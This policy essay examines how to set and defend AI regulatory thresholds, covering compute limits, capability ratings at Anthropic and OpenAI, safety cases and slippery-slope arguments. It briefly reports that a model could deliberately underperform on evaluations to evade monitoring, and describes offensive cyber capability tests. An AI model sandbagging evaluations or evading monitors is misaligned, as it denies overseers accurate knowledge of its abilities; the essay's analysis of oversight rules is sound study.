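The expected cost is lowest with the line at 11 doublings, where it is 4.5. It rises only to 5 at 10 or 12, but reaches 12.5 at 15. A 1% increase in compute is about 0.014 of a doubling, and raising the line from 11 by that much adds about 0.0001 to the expected cost. The objector is therefore right that a slightly higher limit would have done just as well. But each further step adds more than the one before, and at 15 the same 1% increase adds more than 500 times as much as it does at 11.

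The answer changes if going slightly too far is as bad as going much too far. Suppose that passing the danger point brings a fixed loss, however small the overshoot, while stopping early still brings a loss of 1 per unit. If the fixed loss is 5, the best line is at 15. If it is 10 or more, the best line is at 10, the bottom of the range. Someone who thinks that crossing the danger point means extinction should therefore want to stop at the first point where they cannot rule danger out. They will have to defend the bottom of the range with particular care, because it alone determines where the line goes.

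Where the line should go also depends on what the rule requires. If developers above the line only have to file a report, setting the line too low wastes some staff time, so it makes sense to set it far below any likely danger. A ban at the same point might prevent a new medicine from being developed. The same beliefs about danger can therefore support a low threshold for reporting and a much higher one for a ban.

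### The dispute over the two mistakes

If two people agree about the range and still want different lines, the example suggests that they disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Kaplan is an exception, because he doubts that there is a danger point anywhere nearby. But many people who argue about AI limits accept that there is some danger, and where they draw the line depends largely on how bad they think one mistake would be relative to the other.

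Grace thinks the ratio is very high, though she gives no figure. She considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much, and calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of doing too little. She adds that badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers the less harmful mistake. With a ratio of 99 to 1, the best line in the example would be at 10.1.

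*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on LessWrong twenty days after Grace's essay, takes the opposite view. Wolajacy argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate risk of human extinction, and fears that a pause would mean it is never built. On this account, AI is advancing quickly because of enormous investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would leave, and only Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would still drive AI progress.

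In the example, stopping one unit too early was a small mistake. But if wolajacy is right, stopping anywhere could lose superintelligence for good, so a line partway up the scale would give it up just as surely as a line at the bottom. The choice is then mostly whether to stop at all. Somebody who thought losing superintelligence was a fifth as bad as extinction would go ahead if the chance of extinction were below 20% and stop if it were above. A compromise on where to draw the line would satisfy neither side, which may be one reason they rarely try to bargain.

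The claim that a pause would be permanent is doubtful. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s and recovered both times, though the sums were tiny by today's standards. If chips kept improving during a pause, restarting would get cheaper every year. A delay of decades seems a more realistic fear than a permanent halt, but it would still be a serious loss for people who might otherwise have lived to see the benefits.

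Grace's claim about bad rules also has a weakness. A strict limit in one country could make an overshoot more likely by driving developers to another country with fewer safeguards. This doesn't overturn her view of the stakes, but it means a lower limit isn't always safer.

### The numbers that governments have chosen

Governments have set their thresholds without any such calculation, mostly by looking at the largest models of the day and picking a round number nearby.

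| Line | Level | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | In force |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency and incident reports, and safety frameworks from the larger developers | In force since January 2026 |
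| New York, RAISE Act | $500 million in revenue, for developers of frontier models | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

European negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. The Commission explained that this threshold would catch GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, then the most advanced models, whose capabilities nobody understood well. That is a reason to draw a line near 10²⁵, but not to choose 10²⁵ over, say, 8 × 10²⁴. The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, comes from guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than that amount and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission reasoned that training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much compute. An earlier draft had suggested 10²², so the threshold rose tenfold during a few months of consultation.

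France and Germany later wanted to raise the higher line to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had made a review one of its priorities for the year. By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Union amended the Act in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and in September *Beyond Training* still listed 10²⁵ as the figure in force.

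Whether the threshold is too low depends on its purpose. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If the purpose is to watch the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models improve. But a model that was worrying in 2023 has not become harmless just because newer models are more capable.

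There is even a case for lowering the compute limit if its purpose is to catch a fixed level of capability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, developers could match it with about an eighth as much compute. A fixed limit therefore gradually allows more capable models, even as it covers a larger number of models.

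*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to raise the European line to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The Commission can change the number, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. The French and German concern that a low threshold would burden local companies is legitimate, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the models are. A government that wants a higher number for that reason should also say how much extra risk it would accept.

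In the United States, Biden's October 2023 order put the general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, above the estimated compute of any model then available. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but California's legislature adopted the same number in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California law counts fine-tuning and other later changes as part of a model's compute. It also requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the definitions. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on compute, and later amendments replaced this with the revenue test.

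None of these laws forbids anyone to train a large model. Proposals for international agreements often would, and their thresholds vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these proposals. Four specify thresholds, with outright bans starting at 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence. MIRI's proposal would also monitor training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban anyone from using more than 10²³ to improve an existing model. Without that last limit, a developer could make a powerful old model much more capable without starting a new training run.

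The two proposals that ban training above 10²⁷ operations also set different limits on how fast a group of chips may work. At the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second in Anthony Aguirre's proposal, developers would need at least 116 days to reach 10²⁷. At Miotti's limit of 10¹⁹, they would need more than three years, so inspectors would have far longer to notice a violation.

Holmes's remark that a line could be a little to one side does not cover the gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷. That gap is a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, which is as wide as the whole range in the example. MIRI's limit would make it illegal to train many models of a kind people already use every day, so an objector can fairly ask what is wrong with those models. MIRI can answer that better methods will keep making each unit of compute more dangerous, and that overshooting could kill everyone. Supporters of a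 limit at 10²⁷ have to explain why they are confident that nothing below it could kill everyone.

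## Deciding the borderline cases

An official who knows how much compute went into a model can tell which side of 10²⁶ FLOP it is on. Capability thresholds are harder to apply because companies have mostly written them in vague words. Anthropic designed one partly to catch models that could "substantially increase" a novice's ability to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

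More testing helps when people don't know what a model can do, but they can agree about its abilities and still disagree about whether those put it over such a line. Suppose a trial found that novices using a model completed 40% more of the steps toward making a pathogen than novices using only the internet. A larger trial would make the figure more reliable, but it would not show whether 40% is "substantial". The model would be a borderline case, and somebody would have to decide how to treat it.

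### Who has to prove what

The rule's default for inconclusive evidence matters a lot. A company could treat a model as below the line until someone shows that it has crossed, or as over the line until someone shows that it hasn't.

Suppose that, after seeing all the test results, a panel of experts thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can give serious help with a cyberattack. If the company needs extra safeguards only when the panel is at least 90% sure that the model can do this, it can release the model without them. If it needs the safeguards unless the panel is at least 90% sure that the model *can't*, it has to add them, because the panel is only 70% sure. Given the same evidence, the two rules give opposite results whenever the panel's estimate is between 10% and 90%.

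The default can therefore matter more than the wording of the threshold. The default, like the position of the line, should depend on how bad each mistake would be.

The default also affects how hard a company looks for danger. A company that needs safeguards only after someone has shown that its model is dangerous can save money by testing lightly. If the company instead has to show that the model is below the line, it has a reason to test more, but also to pick tests that are likely to give reassuring results.

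Showing that a model lacks an ability is becoming harder, because the model may be able to hide it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught. A poor score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have done better. OpenAI's framework tells evaluators either to find a way around this problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

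A strict default can also go too far. Nobody can prove that a model will never help with an attack, so a rule that required certainty would cover every chatbot. The rule has to specify how sure people need to be.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Level 3 (ASL-3) required better protection against model theft and measures to stop the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had decided its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards.

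Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on the relevant tests. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it could not rule this out, so it applied them as a precaution. It said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. If the policy had required proof that the model was over the threshold, the same evidence would have let Anthropic release it with weaker safeguards.

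This was a fairly easy case for a strict default because the company could still release the model. It could also lift the safeguards later, but it could not recover a stolen model. The decision would have been much harder if being over the line had meant stopping work.

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it adopted a third version without that unilateral promise, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others went ahead. Under the new policy, the company would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. "Leading" and "significant" are also vague, and when it is unclear whether they apply, the default is now to continue development.

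Amodei's November essay has a similar default. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By that wording, Anthropic would not have to stop merely because it was unsure. It has still chosen to slow down in some ways, including delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delay, without a halt to other research, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

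### Astra

OpenAI's 2023 framework looked stricter about the most dangerous models than its 2025 version. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reached Critical until the company had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

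On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Like Anthropic, it acted before it was sure, pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls but allowing other work to continue.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was responding partly to Astra and partly to the Hugging Face incident, which involved a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework because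 models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave Astra the Critical rating on September 1. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

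Two days later OpenAI released Astra, initially limiting its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers. Whether the company had followed its own rule depends on what "halt further development" means. In its defense, the halt was supposed to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate controls, and the company did introduce new ones. But some work on Astra continued while OpenAI was still putting them in place. OpenAI also restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before it announced the rating. On August 18 it was still planning the update it had expected to finish before reaching Critical.

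Giving Astra the rating raised a second vague question, because OpenAI can release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards to catch some of the rest. But AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework in 2025 for setting no level of assurance for safeguards, so outsiders can't tell from the framework whether 91.5% is enough.

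In December the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, published the results of its own tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models attacked a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI thinks this supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

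The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A skeptic could fairly say that breaking into one simulated network does not prove that a model can break into "many hardened real-world critical systems", so this test alone would not be enough if the rule required such proof. But if the rule required OpenAI to show that the models were *below* Critical, the result would make that almost impossible.

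### Waiting for a safety case

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra was safe enough to release. One alternative is to require a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe, and to let outside auditors reject it. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) supports requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities make AI models hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or reactors.

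Westover (2026) expects this approach to fail in practice, though it seems to put the burden of proof where cautious people would want it. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to judge long, confusing arguments without an agreed method, while under great pressure to let development continue. They might also favor some companies over others.

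If the auditors held companies strictly to the rule, they would reject the safety case for every dangerous model, and development would soon stop. Westover expects them to give way instead. Tests might not produce strong evidence of danger even when the danger was high, and auditors might accept the lack of such evidence as good enough. Companies would then carry on much as before, with official approval. Although the rule would still require them to prove safety, in practice the people who wanted to stop development would have to prove danger.

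Westover also thinks that safety cases would stop development too late, even if auditors could always tell whether releasing a model would cause direct harm. A driver heading for a cliff should brake well before the edge, even if he knows exactly where it is, because the brakes may work more slowly than he expects. A company that has nearly built a model too dangerous to release already has something worth stealing. Governments also need time to negotiate, and a company that slows down now is easier to believe than one that promises to stop later.

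OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement illustrates the problem. One way for a model to reach Critical is to speed up AI research so much that, for several months, a generation of progress takes about four weeks instead of five months. If confirming this took three months, OpenAI would have built about three more generations by then. OpenAI's framework includes an earlier sign to avoid this delay, a research agent better than any human scientist, but people could also disagree about whether an agent meets that standard.

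A company can give itself more time to prepare by setting an earlier threshold. OpenAI has a High level below Critical, and under its framework, work on safeguards should start when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. It first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, about six months before it suspected that Astra was Critical. Despite this timely warning, OpenAI did not finish preparing. It defined many of its stronger security requirements only in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

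The gap between one model and the next can also be large. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's network, and Astra always did. A pass-or-fail test can exaggerate the difference, since Sol may have come close. But a company that waits for a borderline model before slowing down may find its next model already well over the line.

Westover prefers rules that do not require anyone to judge each model's safety. One is a six-month waiting period before companies may use a new model for AI research. Another would cut the computing they use for such research, perhaps to 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or to nothing. These rules would hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones, and officials would still have to decide what counted as AI research. But the rules could take effect before anyone had worked out how to write a convincing safety case. Westover still wants governments to consider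 the risks of particular models when setting the overall pace.

Amodei does want decisions about particular models. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes letting the government block releases, and even training or internal use, when a model poses an unacceptable risk. He wants a "well-defined administrative process" so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants the government to have this power, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

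### What a decision procedure needs

A good process could still meet part of Amodei's demand. It can settle in advance who decides whether a network is "hardened" and what happens if experts disagree, though it won't resolve their disagreement.

OpenAI already has a rule like this on a small scale. When its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are still discussing it and haven't proved that anything is wrong.

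A decision about a whole model takes longer than 30 minutes, but the rule for it should also state a default and how much certainty is needed to overcome it. For example, a company might have to treat a model as Critical unless its evaluators think there is less than a 10% chance that it is. The evaluators' estimate would still be a judgment, but everyone would know what the company had to do as a result.

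The rule should also name the person or body that decides. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. All three belong to the company that profits if the model is released. A government agency would have less to gain, though Westover's worry about pressure would still apply.

A deadline matters because a model may be in use while it is under review. OpenAI announced a Critical rating 25 days after saying that it could not rule one out. If the reviewers run out of time, the default should take effect, and they can change the decision later if they find better evidence. Without a deadline, whoever benefits from the current situation has a reason to keep asking for more tests.

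Finally, the decider should write down the reasons. OpenAI's framework requires records of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, and the company publishes its reasoning for major releases, though it can redact parts. These records are especially useful when the threshold is vague, because a company whose model goes slightly further than the last approved one will ask for the same treatment. An official with the full record can compare the new model with the first one approved, not just the latest.

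## Keeping the line once it is drawn

Even if officials apply a line perfectly, a later government can move it. Some critics oppose limits on AI because they expect the limits to keep tightening, while some supporters worry that a limit will rise whenever a company is about to reach it. Both groups are predicting what people will do, which requires different evidence than a sorites argument does.

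### Logical and causal slopes

A logical slippery slope is a sorites argument, in which anyone who accepts one case must accept the next. In a causal slope, accepting one case makes people more likely to accept the next, even if they have a good reason to stop. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) counts only the logical kind as a distinct form of argument and classes the causal kind as an ordinary argument from bad consequences. This distinction is useful because someone who predicts bad consequences should be able to explain how they would come about.

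In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will make a decision you oppose, and he describes many ways this can happen. You may see a clear difference between the two decisions and still have reason to oppose the first, because other people will vote on the second. To answer this objection, a defender of an AI limit has to show both that the limit rests on a sound principle and that later voters, judges and legislators are likely to respect that principle.

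### How one step leads to another

One way a first step can lead to the next is by lowering its cost. In Volokh's example, a city considers putting video cameras on its street lamps. Twenty percent of voters oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of each of the last two groups think any cameras would cost too much. A proposal for the full system would therefore get 42% of the vote and fail, while a proposal for plain cameras would get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60%. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they like least, even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

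An AI limit could tighten in the same way. To enforce a cap on training compute, a government needs a register of large data centers and inspectors to visit them. After paying for both, it could lower the cap tenfold at little extra expense, so critics have some reason to fear a creeping ban.

Enforcement can have a similar effect. Volokh imagines voters who would rather keep marijuana legal but who dislike seeing people flout a law even more than they dislike the ban. If a change needs 55% support, a strict ban fails at first because it gets only 50%. A weakly enforced ban passes with 60%, and strict enforcement then also passes with 60%, because these voters now support it. If AI developers started splitting training runs between data centers to stay under a cap, some legislators who never wanted the cap might vote for intrusive inspections.

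A law can also change what people believe. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains that people may take a law's existence as a sign that the reasons for it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Which proposals they accept depends on the reason they think the law had, so a legislature can reduce this risk by stating its reason narrowly. If the stated reason for a cap is that very capable models might escape human control, people have little reason to extend it to spam filters.

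Other mechanisms work through politics. Busy voters may ignore each small change until the changes add up to a large one, and a group that wins one vote looks stronger in the next. A decision can change how many people will defend a position later. Volokh suggests that burdensome gun registration might discourage people from buying guns, leaving fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. With AI this mechanism probably raises limits, since each new model a company sells brings in customers who would miss it and money for lobbying.

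Volokh doesn't think every mechanism is plausible in every case. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible, both of which depend on the government knowing who owns guns. A critic who predicts that a limit on AI will expand should be equally specific about how, rather than saying that "these things always grow."

Fear of a slippery slope can also do harm by leading a majority to reject a modest law it thinks is a good idea. Volokh proposes making the feared second step harder. Gun owners might accept registration, for example, if they had a constitutional right that ruled out confiscation. An AI law could similarly guarantee that developers may train models below a certain size without a license, and require a larger majority to change that guarantee than to pass ordinary laws. But such a guarantee would protect developers much less in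 a country where one parliament can't bind the next.

### Why some lines hold better than others

The economist Thomas Schelling once asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City if the two could not communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. A focal point is an option like these, which people settle on because each expects the others to notice it. It need not be better than the alternatives in any other way.

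Schelling used the idea to explain how enemies limit a war when they can hardly negotiate. He pointed out that "no gas" is a much clearer rule than "some gas". Two armies might both do better with a rule that allowed gas only in defense, or only against soldiers. But each would have to guess which rule the other had in mind, and after the first attack they would argue about whether it had broken the rule. Everyone can recognize the first violation of "no gas". The main powers in Europe kept poison gas off the battlefield throughout the Second World War, although several had large stocks. Fear of retaliation was an important reason, but retaliation is easier to threaten when both sides know what would provoke it.

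A clear line can forbid actions that would do good. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans soldiers from using even tear gas as a method of warfare, though police may use it on a crowd and it would presumably save lives in some battles. Governments have accepted this odd result to avoid arguing about which gases are mild enough to allow.

The blogger Scott Alexander applied Schelling's idea to slippery slopes in a story about Gandhi. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, and he would still be one of the most peaceful people alive, so he accepts. He would be comfortable taking five such pills. But after five he is a little less devoted to peace, so he is comfortable taking five more, and eventually he becomes a murderer. Each pill changes Gandhi's preferences, whereas Quinn's self-torturer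 goes too far with the same preferences throughout.

Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to choose a limit before he starts. He could swear to stop at five pills, then give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is not special until he swears the oath. Alexander calls this kind of line a Schelling fence.

He gives a more familiar example about playing a computer game on a work night. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seems worth losing a little sleep, and it seems just as worthwhile at 12:10. The player does better to treat the decision at midnight as a choice between stopping then and probably playing until morning. Midnight is also an easier stopping time to defend than 12:10, because nothing distinguishes 12:10 from 12:20.

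In another of his examples, a country has 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and the remaining 49% are atheists who would like to ban them all. Believers dislike one another's religions, so nobody protests when the government bans three of them. Members of the banned religions then have no reason to defend the others, and the atheists outnumber the remaining believers by 49% to 48%. The believers would have been safer with a rule against banning any religion, even one they disliked.

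A defender of an AI limit can use the same reasoning. If people give up this limit, they may not settle on the next number up, because that number will be no easier to defend. This argument works only if the current limit is easier to hold than nearby ones. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP has some advantage over 1.3 × 10²⁶ because it is a round number and California copied it from the federal order. But 10²⁷ is just as round, so a government that raised its cap to that number might well be able to keep it there.

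"None" is usually the clearest line, but it is available only before anyone has started. AI companies already use their models for a great deal of research, so a rule against any such use would require them to give up something they depend on. That leaves the equivalent of "some gas", where the parties have to negotiate the exact terms. This is one reason to prefer a simple waiting period, such as 90 days for every significantly more capable model, to a detailed list of permitted kinds of research.

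### Evidence from experiments

*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three experiments that directly tested one of the causal mechanisms, in which people reconsider the boundary of a category after putting something new into it. If a country legalizes cannabis, for instance, people may start to think of "legal drugs" as a category that could include cocaine. In the experiments, people were more likely to put the first and last cases in the same category when the two were more similar. The researchers concluded that slippery slope arguments can have an objective basis.

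This evidence suggests that a legislature that raises a compute cap by 10% would make another 10% look like more of the same, but would not make fully automated AI research look much more acceptable. However, the experiments studied how individuals judge arguments and categories, while a legislature's decisions also depend on lobbyists, elections and procedures. The research is also thin. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) found only a few lines of experimental work on slippery slope thinking, including a study in which people's judgments also depended on who was making the argument.

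Other experiments have examined whether groups can stay on the safe side of a danger when they don't know exactly where it is. In a simplified game, ten players each lose €15 in a catastrophe unless together they pay at least €100. If the other nine have paid €10 each, the tenth should pay €10 too, because it prevents a loss of €15. The players still have to trust one another, because nobody gains by paying if everyone else pays nothing. But once each player expects the others to pay €10, none has a reason to back out.

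Now suppose that the required total could be anything from €50 to €150, with every amount equally likely. Within that range, each extra euro reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who pays. Each player wants the others to pay more but prefers to keep their own money, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the range were only €10 wide, an extra euro would reduce the chance by ten points and save the payer €1.50, so it would again be worth paying. In this game, paying stops being worthwhile for an individual when the range is wider than €15.

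*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this kind of reasoning in the laboratory. When groups knew the threshold, they were almost certain to avoid the catastrophe, even if they didn't know how bad it would be. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. Their later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behavior changed sharply around a dividing line, as their theory predicted. Promises also become less reliable in experiments with an uncertain threshold, where people pledge less than they proposed as a group effort and then contribute less than they pledged.

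*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports similar results. Every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty did the most damage when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better if members showed early that they were willing to contribute and shared the burden fairly.

AI resembles the worst version of these games, since nobody knows where the danger point is and experts disagree about the odds. A legal line can still be exact, but it does not recreate the game with a known threshold. In the laboratory, players who miss a known threshold automatically suffer a loss, whereas a company that trains a model with slightly more compute than the law allows may suffer nothing unless somebody punishes it.

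Penalties can fill that gap. An exact, enforceable line can get people to cooperate even if it is in the wrong place. Suppose the players with the uncertain threshold agree to pay €10 each, and anyone who pays less is fined €12. Everyone then has a reason to pay, wherever the threshold is. But a total of €100 still leaves a 50% chance of catastrophe, because the required amount is as likely to be above €100 as below it.

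A laboratory game leaves out much of what makes AI difficult. The players all know that a catastrophe is possible and roughly how much they would lose, while AI developers disagree about both. A company that holds back may also lose its market to a rival. In the games, the contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. If a single AI developer could cause a disaster by going too far, the restraint of all the others would not prevent it.

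### Fourteen days

The limit on human embryo research is a useful case because people drew an exact line on a continuous process and have argued for decades about whether it would hold. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF) was born in Britain in 1978. A US advisory board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research the following year. In 1982 the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and the committee recommended the same limit in its 1984 report.

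At about that time, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks the axis of the future body. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet a definite individual. The committee considered other lines, including the beginnings of the nervous system at about 22 or 23 days. It accepted that no stage of development was more important than the rest, but it thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety" (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture*, 2017).

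BioEdge (2026) quotes Warnock as saying of the 14-day limit that "it might have been a different number, though not very greatly different". The limit is therefore arbitrary only in the harmless sense that a nearby point would have done as well. She also said that everyone can count up to 14. Her report used the limit to reassure people who feared that scientists would one day grow babies entirely in the laboratory, replying that this was a long way off and that growing an embryo beyond 14 days should be a crime.

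Parliament put the 14-day limit into law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. For the next quarter of a century it restrained almost nobody, because scientists could keep embryos alive outside the body for only about a week. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York came close to the limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) says they reached 14 days, while *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) says 12 or 13. Both teams destroyed their embryos instead of going further.

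People began to call for a longer limit almost at once. The Nuffield Council, an influential British ethics body, held a workshop that December and found no clear case for change. Participants could not identify any particular reason to expect rapid progress from studying older embryos. Some critics saw the calls as a classic slippery slope, in which scientists accept a limit until it starts to constrain their work. But in a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, 48% favored an extension to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep the limit, 10% wanted to ban embryo research and 23% didn't know.

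In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its own 14-day limit in favor of case-by-case review. This changed professional guidance but not British law. Three years later Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, recommended that Parliament extend the legal limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. From about 28 days, scientists can study tissue donated after miscarriages and abortions. Right To Life UK, a campaign group, complains that the regulator ignored overwhelming opposition in its consultation. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, so the responses are a poor guide to public opinion.

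Marsden (2026) reports in *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research* that the regulator's recommendation prompted an 18-month review by the Nuffield Council. On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a legal maximum of 30 days. Anyone who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the regulator would enforce as a condition of the license. The limit in Britain is still 14 days, and it is unclear whether Parliament will change it.

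### Telling revision from erosion

The British limit has lasted 36 years, but it was easy to obey for the first 26. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, makes this point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* and wonders whether the rule was ever a moral constraint. Others think a line can be firm without being permanent. The Nuffield Council's 2025 briefing describes a view of the rule as a fence where people stop and look before deciding whether to go on. On that view, a willingness to reconsider the limit is a sign of good policymaking.

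Both sides can be right about some changes, so it helps to be able to tell a justified revision from the gradual erosion of a line. In the 2017 collection, the law professor Jonathan Montgomery argues that anyone who wants to change the rule needs a compelling scientific case and a new limit as clear and robust as the old one. Four questions build on that advice.

| Question | Revision | Erosion |
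|---|---|---|
| What has changed? | New facts affect the reasons for the line | The line has started to get in somebody's way |
| Where does the argument stop? | It supports the new line but no further move | It would work just as well at the new line |
| What do people compare? | The new line and the original one | The new line and the most recent one |
| Who decides, and when? | The body that set the line, before anyone crosses it | The people under the limit, or anyone after a crossing |

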